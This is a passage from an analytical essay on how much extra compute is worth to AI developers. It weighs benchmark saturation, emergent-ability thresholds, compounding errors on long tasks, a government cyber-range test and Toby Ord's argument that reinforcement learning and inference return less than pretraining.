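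If a curve fitted to one period holds in the next, 2% of the new models should beat it. On the four stable benchmarks, the actual share was within two percentage points of that. Averaged over all six, the error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a prediction that ignores compute and uses a single fixed score per benchmark. Knowing a model's compute therefore helps, but the fixed score already does fairly well over so short a time.

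The ceilings differ greatly between subjects. Zhang and colleagues estimated the best score that a model with 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, could reach at the start and end of their data. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear advantage. On the hard mathematics problems it rose from 3% to 94%. Better training was therefore enough to make small models good at such mathematics, although the early scores alone would have suggested that they were too small. Among leading commercial models, scores on difficult science questions rose with training compute, but scores on two mathematics tests showed no such pattern.

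On the older of the two leaderboards, scores on all six benchmarks had stopped improving by the third period, and on five of them more compute brought little or no gain. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the tests were too old or that their answers had leaked into training data. Benchmarks commonly saturate, meaning that they no longer separate models well. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 benchmarks and classed 42.9% of those less than two years old as saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old.

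Benchmark scores can level off while capability keeps rising. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) fits a curve to MMLU-Pro scores, finds that it levels off near 95%, and calculates that each further tenfold increase in compute adds only one or two percentage points. The same pattern would appear if every tenfold increase raised the capability index by the same amount. At Ho and colleagues' average slope, that amount is 0.39 index units. On a benchmark of steepness 1, this gain lifts a score of 50% by ten points, a score of 90% by three and a score of 95% by one and a half, because higher scores leave less room for improvement on the test.

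### How far a stitched index answers the argument

Scores on any fixed test saturate because they can't exceed 100%, but an index that combines many tests need not saturate, since researchers can keep adding harder ones. A model near the maximum score on MMLU-Pro can still outscore others on research-level mathematics. Saturation on one benchmark therefore doesn't establish a ceiling on capability, so the argument from MMLU-Pro fails.

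Using the index doesn't address Ord's complaint about cost, which applies in full to a straight line on the index. It only partly helps settle whether the gain per doubling falls. The index removes one cause of a false bend, but finding out whether k falls requires measuring it at higher compute with methods held fixed. The frontier's steady rise over time can't replace those measurements, because faster improvement in methods could make up for a falling k. A rising index shows that models have not reached a ceiling yet, though one may still exist.

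The index is also least reliable at the top, where a ceiling would appear. Ho and colleagues note that some benchmarks contain many errors, which cap the score a model can reach. If a tenth of the answer key were wrong, a perfect model would score about 90%, and on a benchmark of steepness 1 the formula would place it only 2.2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, however capable it was. Without harder tests to correct this, the index would flatten even if models kept improving. Ho and colleagues also think the fit overestimates the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks because so few models do well on them, which could make the first models to score on those benchmarks look better than they are.

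A single index can also hide skills that have stopped improving with compute. Zhang and colleagues reduced their six benchmarks to a few underlying factors. Three of these accounted for about 95% of the variation between models, but only the first rose clearly with pretraining compute, while the other two were almost flat. If the leading developers' models behave the same way, an infusion of compute mostly improves whatever the first factor measures, and the figure in months overstates the gain in other skills.

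### Overlapping S-curves in the time horizon

The time horizon has no maximum score, so its exponential growth looks like better evidence against a ceiling. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that the growth may come from several S-curves, one taking over as another levels off. Their model is

time horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base term covers everything developers did before reasoning models, such as larger training runs and better data. The reasoning term is zero for models that were not trained to reason. Each term follows its own S-curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. Ge and colleagues fitted the model to METR's results for 15 frontier models released up to November 2025. The base curve reached its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, in November 2024, and they projected that the reasoning curve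 would reach its own in June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential trend until about July 2026 and then flattens.

They also prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first, then by a shrinking percentage as the curves level off one by one, and finally stops. Past exponential growth is therefore weak evidence about future growth. On this account, exponential growth continues only if developers keep finding advances as large as reasoning.

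METR replies that it has seen no sign of slowing. It adds that the early part of an S-curve looks so much like an exponential that small changes in the data greatly change the estimated ceiling. Ge and colleagues concede much of this. They tested their curves only on the data used to fit them, their model has more parameters than METR's, and they offer it as a plausible alternative to exponential growth rather than a refutation.

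Ge and colleagues' fitted ceilings have already proved too low. They also fitted a single S-curve, with its inflection on 6 June 2025, where such a curve is at half its maximum. GPT-5, released two months later, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the curve's ceiling could not be much above four and a half hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR employee, gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models. METR had published that result in December 2025, before the paper appeared.

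The two-part model did little better. If METR's seven-month doubling time had continued from GPT-5, the frontier time horizon would have reached nearly seven hours in July 2026, about where the combined curve begins to flatten. But METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its horizon at at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, as The Decoder reported in *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The choice of statistical curve cannot explain the gap. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) finds that reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%, which would still leave Mythos Preview above ten hours.

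These failures count against the dates and levels that Ge and colleagues estimated, but not against the idea of successive S-curves, which is equally consistent with a further advance or a longer rise in reasoning. Their model also does not measure returns to compute. Its curves are plotted against release dates, so they cannot show whether more compute would overcome a plateau.

The time horizon also has a practical ceiling, because METR needs tasks long enough that the models fail them. The set it used for these estimates had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and only five took people 16 hours or more. If horizons had levelled off in that range, the cause could have been either the models or a shortage of long tasks.

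## The view that capability comes in threshold jumps

An increase in compute that barely raises average test scores may still take a model past the threshold for a new ability. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of AI-written computer programs that worked from about 65% to about 75%. A billion-dollar budget would apparently raise it only to about 80%. But CSET adds that fairly small improvements may be enough to "unlock" valuable or risky capabilities.

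If a capability threshold lies just ahead, a modest amount of extra compute could be worth far more than the few months of progress it would be worth if capability grew smoothly. If the next threshold is far off, even a large amount could bring almost no practical gain. Suppose a model needs three times its present training compute to do some valuable job unaided. A 3.5-fold increase would be enough, while a 2.5-fold increase would produce a somewhat better model that still can't do the job. If the job needs thirty times the compute, even a tenfold increase is not enough.

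### Emergent abilities and the reply about scoring

Wei and colleagues made this idea prominent in language model research with their 2022 paper, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not (*Emergence*, 2025). They tested models on tasks after showing them a few worked examples, without further training. Models did no better than chance up to a certain scale, and much better beyond it. According to *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), Wei and colleagues documented more than 100 such abilities. Arithmetic, for example, appeared at about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, in a model with 13 billion parameters.

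Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of score creates the jumps. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they argued that all-or-nothing scores, such as whether an answer matches exactly, rise sharply at some scale, while the probability that the model gives to the correct text improves smoothly and predictably. For example, if a model adding numbers gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right 3% of the time. At 80% per digit, it gets the whole answer right 33% of the time, and at 95%, 77% of the time.

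*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes another mundane explanation for apparent jumps in capability, which is that larger models get predictably better at using the examples in a prompt and gain more from later training in following instructions.

If some measure of performance improves smoothly while the all-or-nothing score jumps, a developer can track that measure in small models and estimate how much compute the jump will take. But the all-or-nothing score is still the right one for many purposes, because people often need the whole answer, and a sum with four correct digits out of five is wrong.

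### Jumps that remain under smoother scores

Some jumps also remain when the score is changed. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training examples. At many sizes the models fell into two clusters, those that could do the longer sums and those that couldn't. The share of models that succeeded rose gradually with size, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. Researchers usually train a single model at each size, so they could see a sudden jump or a fairly smooth rise depending on the seed.

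The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact matching with a continuous measure of error. They also tested real language models, erasing the last layer of two Qwen2.5 models and retraining each with 80 random seeds on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up a tenth of the mix, the runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into a group that scored near zero and a group that scored at least as well as guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter model always scored around the level of guessing or above. The groups differed mostly in whether the model had learned to answer in the required format, so this is evidence of a jump in a very modest skill.

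*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that capabilities emerge when a model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words it draws on to predict the next one, learn to focus on only a few of those words. The researchers followed models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, through training, with ten random seeds per size. One task was to continue a repeated string. For most of training, a model gave the right continuation almost no probability, then the probability rose sharply within a short interval. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned the task, while some smaller ones never did, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

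The jump coincided with a change in a few attention heads. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the model just after the jump into the model just before it, the earlier model could do the task. This is good evidence that something inside the model changed abruptly. But these jumps happened during training, in models far smaller than frontier models, and a frontier model may acquire so many skills this way that no single one stands out.

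Researchers still can't reliably predict where a jump will come. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. The other 28 include sudden breakthroughs, but also tasks where larger models did worse, where there was no trend, or where the results were too noisy, so thresholds may not explain most of the unpredictability. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), which tries to predict task performance without assuming a fixed curve, still describes reliable prediction as a challenge. Zhang and colleagues had more success predicting the scores of the best models at each level of compute, but a developer can't use a forecast of the best score across many developers to know whether its own next run will succeed.

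### Small gains per step and large gains per task

Even if every underlying skill improves smoothly, long tasks can produce a jump in use. If a model completes each step with probability p and any mistake ruins the task, it completes a task of t steps with probability p^t. The longest task that it completes with success rate s is then

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula by assuming that every step has the same chance of success and that the model never corrects a mistake.

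| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing 50 steps | Steps completed with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 |
| 95% | 7.7% | 14 |
| 99% | about 60% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 693 |

Raising a model's success rate on single steps from 90% to 99% takes it from almost always failing the 50-step task to succeeding more often than not, though on a single-step test the same gain can look like the end of a nearly saturated benchmark. Someone who hands over the task only to models that usually succeed would go from never using the model for it to using it regularly.

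To test this, Sinha and colleagues used a task with easy steps that required no outside knowledge or planning. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word and added its number to a running total. All but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma3 models got the first step right nearly every time, but even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the share of error-free runs fell below half within 15 turns. With a constant 99% accuracy per step, that would have taken 69 turns.

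Larger models kept going for considerably longer, and the benefit of size didn't seem to shrink. The researchers chose not to fit a scaling law because they had at most four model sizes from any one family.

Accuracy per step also fell as the task went on. When the researchers inserted false totals into the record of earlier turns, models made more mistakes, including larger ones. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected. Reasoning helped even more when a model had to add many numbers in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage four steps without reasoning, while the reasoning model R1 managed over 100. At a required accuracy of 80%, GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps, compared with 432 for Claude-4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

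That is a fivefold gap between leading models of the same year, on a task so simple that a single-step test would hardly separate them. Sinha and colleagues point out that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks, because real tasks offer many possible actions and often let a model undo a mistake.

The case for thresholds is weaker than the table suggests once we consider how much compute such a jump takes. Suppose the number of steps a model can complete grows with compute at the elasticity that Whitfill and colleagues estimated for time horizons, 0.454. Raising the success rate per step from 90% to 99% multiplies that number by about 10.5, which takes nearly 180 times the compute. Ten times the compute would raise the chance of completing the 50-step task from 0.5% to 16%. If the chance was already 10%, it would rise to 45%. These gains are large but spread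 over several orders of magnitude of compute.

The rise is steeper if a model detects failed steps and retries them. With up to three independent attempts per step, a model that succeeds on half its attempts completes 87.5% of steps and 0.1% of 50-step tasks. One that succeeds on 80% of its attempts completes 99.2% of steps and 67% of the tasks. Detecting and retrying failed steps could therefore bring the rise much closer to a threshold than the simple formula does.

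### A recent jump on a hacking test

Cybersecurity tests have this structure because an attacker must complete a chain of steps and can usually retry. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, builds simulated company networks and measures whether AI models can break into them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers its hardest network so far, which has stronger security controls than an earlier one and no planted way in.

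Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the test, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network for the test, and its chief executive said it had expected the test to hold for a lot longer. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its simulated networks. AISI ran the tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off.

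Graded tests show a smaller jump between the same two generations. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the average success rate on one set of attack scenarios rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. On another set, the success rate on hard challenges rose from 17% to 39%, and neither model solved any in the most difficult class. On an older AISI network, which takes 32 steps to break into, the average number of steps completed rose gradually, but full completion came suddenly. AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Claude Mythos Preview 22, but Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, in three of its ten attempts.

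Compounding alone probably doesn't explain the result on the hardest network. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about four months later. At the recent pace, the time horizon doubles about once in that time, and under the simple formula one doubling turns a success rate into its square root. The lowest true success rate that fits comfortably with 12 successes in 12 runs is about 78%, which would imply 61% one doubling earlier. A model with a 61% success rate would be unlikely to fail every run. Either cyber skills improved faster than the general trend, or repair and retrying made the transition from failure to success steeper.

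AISI's test supports the claim that usefulness can change abruptly from one generation of models to the next. But none of this evidence shows how much compute a developer needs to make the same jump. The test compares models, which may differ in methods and training data as well as compute, so it can't show whether ten times the compute with unchanged methods would have been enough.

### The feedback threshold

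The threshold with the largest possible payoff comes when AI improves AI research fast enough to keep accelerating its own progress. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up even though the number of researchers, the supply of chips and all other outside inputs stay fixed. In their model, this happens when the product of three quantities is greater than 1.

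- The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set it to 1.
- The response of research to capability is the proportional rise in research effort, or roughly in research productivity, for each extra ECI point.
- The response of capability to efficiency is the number of ECI points gained per unit of the natural logarithm of efficiency. They take this to be 6.5, the same as their slope for training compute, on the assumption that better methods help equally at every scale.

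The condition is therefore met if one ECI point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. A 1% rise in efficiency adds 0.065 ECI points, which at 15% per point makes research about 1% more productive. That is just enough to keep efficiency growing at a constant percentage rate, even though each improvement is harder to find than the last. If a point raises productivity by more than about 15%, growth speeds up, and if by less, growth fades unless developers add people or chips.

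Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate how much productivity actually rises with each point of capability. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% a point. At 15% a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold. The researchers think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it comes from engineers' own judgment and engineering is only part of research.

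The 15% threshold is less sensitive to the slope than it first appears, although it still depends on the growth rate of research effort, which is poorly measured. The slope of 6.5 is probably an overestimate, and switching to the slope of about 4 points found within the Llama families would alone raise the threshold to 25%. But a lower slope also means that better methods contributed more to past progress. If efficiency has grown sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, while research effort tripled, the return to research is 1.6 instead of 1, which brings the threshold back to about 15%.

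If the response were constant, the gap between 9% and 15% would put a feedback jump far off. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average over the past two years may understate the response today. Ten times as much compute adds about nine ECI points at the Llama slope. If the response reaches 15% within those nine points, a developer with the extra compute would cross the threshold up to eight months before the frontier would at 14 points a year, and the developer's lead could then grow.

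Just above the threshold, progress speeds up only slowly, so most of the benefit of crossing it would come later rather than in an immediate jump. The speedup might also stop early. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up some parts of research and the remaining parts become the bottleneck. If training consists of two processes that cost the same and AI makes one of them almost free, total efficiency doubles and then stalls until the other process improves.

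### Valuing an infusion as a chance of crossing

A developer that doesn't know where the next threshold lies can value an infusion by its chance of crossing it. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in the next three orders of magnitude of training compute. Then, for an infusion of up to a thousandfold,

probability of crossing = log₁₀(m) / 3

A tenfold infusion of compute has a 33% chance of crossing the threshold, a 3.5-fold infusion has an 18% chance, and a doubling has a 10% chance. If crossing is worth V to the developer, the expected value of the infusion is V times this probability, plus the value of the ordinary improvement in the model. If the developer is only 50% sure that a threshold lies in this range, the probabilities are halved.

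The expected value rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, as capability does on the smooth view, and converts to months in the same way. If the frontier's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, it grows tenfold in 10.2 months, and the frontier has the same 33% chance of crossing a threshold in that time. The infusion is therefore still worth 10.2 months on average, but the outcome varies more, because the developer has only a one-in-three chance of crossing a threshold and gaining an ability it did not have before.

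The result depends heavily on where the developer expects the threshold to be. Suppose results from smaller models suggest that it is close, so that half of the probability falls within the first half of an order of magnitude and the rest is spread evenly over the remaining two and a half. A 3.5-fold infusion then has a 51% chance of crossing the threshold, and a tenfold one has a 60% chance. A developer would pay far more for the first few doublings than for the next few, because the first few provide most of the value. If the evidence instead rules out a threshold within the first order of magnitude, neither infusion has any chance of crossing it. Better predictions of jumps would therefore be very valuable to anyone pricing extra compute.

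If frontier training behaves like the small models that Zhao and colleagues studied, whether a model acquires a skill depends on luck as well as compute. A developer whose training run has a 20% chance of producing some skill could use ten times as much compute for ten runs of the same size instead of one large run. If the runs were independent, there would be an 89% chance that at least one succeeded. Researchers can hardly check whether frontier training behaves this way, because repeating frontier runs is so expensive.

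The spread of outcomes also shrinks when a developer cares about many capabilities. With 30 independent thresholds scattered evenly over three orders of magnitude of compute, a tenfold increase in compute would cross ten on average and usually between seven and thirteen. An index averaging all 30 capabilities would rise fairly smoothly, even though each capability arrived in a jump. Thresholds therefore make the value of extra compute most uncertain when one capability, such as speeding up AI research, accounts for most of what the developer hopes to gain.

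## The view that reinforcement learning and inference return less than pretraining

The value of extra compute may depend on whether the developer uses it for pretraining, reinforcement learning (RL) or inference, and a single slope for training compute doesn't capture any such difference. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Toby Ord argues that RL returns far less than pretraining, with inference in between. He bases this mostly on charts that OpenAI published about its own models.

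### The slopes in OpenAI's charts

When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics contest. One plots accuracy against the compute used for RL, the other against the compute used at inference. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but both axes are logarithmic and span about two orders of magnitude, and the points on each chart lie close to a straight line.

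Increasing compute 100-fold raises accuracy from about 20% to about 80% on the inference chart, but only from about 33% to about 66% on the RL chart. The RL line is half as steep, so Ord concludes that going from 20% to 80% through RL would take twice as many orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times the compute.

The factor of 10,000 comes from treating the RL line as the middle of an S-curve, as Ord does, since accuracy can't pass 100%. On the S-curve that the capability index uses, the step from 20% to 80% is twice as large as the step from 33% to 66%, so it takes four orders of magnitude of compute instead of two. Extending the line straight would give a factor of about 4,300, because 33 points take two orders of magnitude and 60 points would take 3.6.

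Ord then looks for the same pattern in later models. When OpenAI launched o3, it showed a training curve on which accuracy on another version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude of RL compute. If accuracy follows an S-curve, going from 20% to 80% would take about 4,500 times as much compute. This roughly matches the earlier pattern, given that the numbers were read off a slide.

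Two further checks compare how many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) different models need to perform equally well. OpenAI used about ten times as much RL compute to train o3 as o1. If ten times as much RL compute is worth about three times as much inference compute, o1 should match o3 when it writes about three times as many tokens, and OpenAI's charts show that it does. Similarly, o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on a coding test and a science test. This second check is weak, because Ord has no figure for GPT-5's RL compute and only notes that a further tenfold increase would fit. Successive models also differ in more than RL, but any other improvements would make these checks overstate RL's return.

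### The link to pretraining

Neither o1 chart involves pretraining. To bring it in, Ord cites older estimates by Andy Jones and by Epoch AI, and takes them to mean that 1,000 times more inference matches 100 times more training. One order of magnitude of pretraining is then worth 1.5 of inference, and since each order of inference is worth two of RL, it is worth three of RL. In terms of the slope k from the capability index,

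gain = k × ln(pretraining multiple) + (2k/3) × ln(inference multiple) + (k/3) × ln(RL multiple)

At these rates, a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which Ord here rounds to 100 times the pretraining compute, would take 1,000 times the inference compute or a million times the RL compute. If ten times the pretraining compute is worth 8.4 months of progress, ten times the RL compute is worth 2.8 months.

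The figure of 1.5 is the least certain number in the calculation. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 models to play Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board. The models could use more inference compute to search further ahead before each move. On the largest board, a model with ten times the training played equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. That is a saving of about 1.2 orders of magnitude, so 100 times the training substitutes for about 225 times the inference, rather than the 1,000 times implied by 1.5.

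Jones's experiment also involved no pretraining, because its models learned Hex entirely through self-play, a form of RL. Taken at face value, it implies that an order of magnitude more RL compute is equivalent to 1.2 orders of magnitude more inference compute, whereas Ord's reading of the o1 charts implies half an order. Hex is an easy case for RL because practice games are unlimited, every game has a clear winner and there is a perfect strategy to converge on. The result shows that RL does not always give a poor return, but it provides little evidence about pretraining a language model.

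Better evidence on that comes from *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, by MIRI, a research organisation concerned with AI risk. MIRI compared language models by how many tokens they needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Models at one level of training compute needed about 111,000 tokens, and models with a tenth of that compute needed 1.6 million. MIRI describes the gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but a ratio of 14 is 1.2 orders, almost the same as in Hex. Ord wrote in an earlier Forethought essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, that ten times the inference often does as much as 3 to 10 times the pretraining.

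The table shows how much the choice matters. The last column assumes throughout that one order of inference is worth two of RL.

| Source of the training–inference rate | Inference that matches 10 times the pretraining | RL that matches it |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's reading | 32 times | 1,000 times |
| Jones | 15 times | 225 times |
| MIRI's token counts | 14 times | 210 times |
| Forethought's range | 10 to 100 times | 100 to 10,000 times |

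All of these rates hold only over a limited range. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* puts that range at a few orders of magnitude, beyond which trading one kind of compute for the other brings diminishing returns. A step as large as GPT-3 to GPT-4 takes 1,000 times the inference, which is already near the end of that range.

Ord also gives a reason for the low return to RL. In pretraining, a model gets a signal from every token it tries to predict. In RL, it may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the final answer was right, so Ord estimates that RL yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining. This can't explain the slope by itself, because needing a constant multiple of the compute shifts the whole curve to the right on a logarithmic axis without changing its steepness.

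The curve gets flatter only if the handicap grows during training, which could happen if answers get longer. If their length rises in proportion to the number of training steps, compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times the steps, and the slope halves. If longer answers explain much of the flattening, developers could recover some of the return by keeping answers short.

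### Why RL was cheap at first

Developers scaled up RL despite its poor returns because they started from almost no RL compute. Suppose o1's RL took 1% as much compute as its pretraining. Using ten times as much RL would then have raised the total cost of training by only 9%. Ord thinks something like this happened between o1 and o3, and estimates that by October 2025 developers had increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training.

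If RL uses s times as much compute as pretraining, increasing RL compute tenfold multiplies total training compute by (1 + 10s) / (1 + s). If total training compute doubles and all the extra goes to RL, RL compute rises by a factor of (1 + 2s) / s. The last column below gives the equivalent increase in pretraining compute, using Ord's rate of three orders of magnitude of RL compute to one of pretraining.

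| RL compute relative to pretraining | Total training compute after ten times the RL | Increase in RL if the total doubles | Equivalent increase in pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times | 102 times | 4.7 times |
| 3.75% | 1.3 times | 29 times | 3.1 times |
| 10% | 1.8 times | 12 times | 2.3 times |
| 100% | 5.5 times | 3 times | 1.4 times |

The second row is a real case, DeepSeek's R1-Zero. When RL is this small relative to pretraining, a developer gains more by putting the new compute into RL, even though RL's slope is only a third of pretraining's. At Ord's rate, this advantage disappears when RL compute reaches about 13% of pretraining compute. When the two are equal, doubling total compute by adding RL has the same effect as multiplying pretraining compute by 1.4, while spending the same compute on pretraining would triple it.

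A chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that its RL compute had already caught up with its pretraining compute. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not quite there. Once the two are equal, scaling up RL increases total training compute nearly in proportion, and another millionfold increase is out of reach. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips. Ord calculates that a millionfold increase would require replacing each chip with five data centres of the same size and using five years' worth of the world's electricity. He expected perhaps one more tenfold increase in RL compute before further increases added substantially to the total.

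This result applies only if a developer puts all its new compute into RL, which none has to do. With the slopes in Ord's formula, the best division of training compute is three parts pretraining to one part RL, whatever the total. A developer that keeps this ratio while increasing its compute tenfold gains one order of magnitude from pretraining, and RL adds the equivalent of another third of an order of magnitude of pretraining. The low slope limits what RL adds, but the extra compute is still worth at least as much as it was when developers only did pretraining.

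Ord's pessimism therefore also depends on the claim that scaling up pretraining had already stalled. If pretraining can't use more compute, a tenfold increase in training compute yields only the third of an order of magnitude from RL. OpenAI's smaller training run for GPT-5 in 2025 fits that claim, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* attributes it to market pressure, which left little time to scale up post-training, the stage that includes RL. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it had worked out how to scale up post-training.

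Progress at the frontier hasn't slowed since Ord wrote. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, the frontier rose by about 19 ECI points a year. Better methods could explain much of that rise, so it doesn't refute the exchange rates, but it is evidence against the idea that progress would falter once the RL gains that took little compute ran out.

Inference and training use the same chips, so a developer has to divide its compute between them. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* derives a rule for the split that reaches a given performance with the least total compute. If adding β orders of magnitude of training compute reduces the inference compute needed by α orders of magnitude, the developer should put a fraction α / (α + β) of its compute into training. That fraction is 60% at Ord's rate (β = 1, α = 1.5) and 54% at the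 rate from Hex. The disputed rate affects the split much less than it affects the size of the gain.

### Gains that come from longer answers

RL raises scores partly by teaching a model to reason for longer, which uses more inference compute on every question. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tries to separate the gains from longer reasoning from the other gains from RL. He compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumes was its base. He looks at how much better the reasoning model did at the base model's answer length, and how much more it gained by writing up to 30 times as much.

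On hard mathematics problems, RL added 6 percentage points at equal length, and longer reasoning added 28. On GPQA Diamond, RL added 9 points and longer reasoning 15, and on a mock version of AIME, they added 4 and 45. Longer reasoning thus accounted for 63% to 92% of the gain. Two Epoch AI researchers had earlier put its share at about half, but they credited RL with everything the model gained with its hidden reasoning switched off, even though it still wrote about twice as much as the base model in that mode.

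A developer spends compute on training a model once, but on long answers every time someone uses it. An infusion of compute that allows a larger RL run may therefore leave the developer without enough compute to run the resulting model at its full capability.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) grants much of this, including that where a model can solve a task at all, more inference often improves results more cheaply than more RL. It adds that RL also opens up tasks that the earlier model couldn't do with any amount of inference, including many of METR's. Its main objection is that the cost of long answers doesn't last, because the price of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, while in December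 GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, which is a rate of about fivefold a year.

Epoch AI warns that this pace may come partly from the use of benchmarks, because small models distilled from larger ones do unusually well on them. But capacity figures support the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reported in November 2026 that agentic inference capacity had grown 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, which suggests that each unit of compute supported about 1.8 times as much work by AI agents as a year earlier.

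Falling costs shorten the time a gain stays out of reach for a developer on a fixed budget. If costs fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, they fall tenfold in 12 to 17 months. The exchange rate at any given date stays the same, because if two developers both cut their costs tenfold, the one with ten times the inference compute still has ten times as much.

RL can also make answers shorter. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes training the model with rewards for correct answers and a penalty for thinking time. On AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved further by lengthening its reasoning again. Ord's split between RL and longer reasoning describes one early model, and training for brevity could change it.

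### What measured RL curves look like

Epoch AI also objects to Ord's estimate of the RL slope. The o1 charts have few points and no numbers on their horizontal axes, and the slope may depend on details that outsiders can't see. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it cost so little. The slope also depends on the algorithm. In one published comparison, a newer RL recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a widely used method. If OpenAI's RL slope doubled while its inference slope stayed the same, RL would return as much as inference.

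That comparison comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, each being one hour on one Nvidia GB200 chip, mostly on training an 8-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems. Every 100 training steps they measured its pass rate on 1,000 problems held out from the same collection, and they fitted this curve:

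R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the pass rate after C units of RL compute, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the pass rate that unlimited compute would reach with that recipe. C_mid is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B is the steepness. Getting from 20% to 80% of the total gain takes 16^(1/B) times the compute, which is 16 times for a steepness of 1 and four times for a steepness of 2.

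Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. Their best recipe, ScaleRL, had a ceiling of 61%. Three repeated runs gave a margin of error of about two percentage points on a ceiling.

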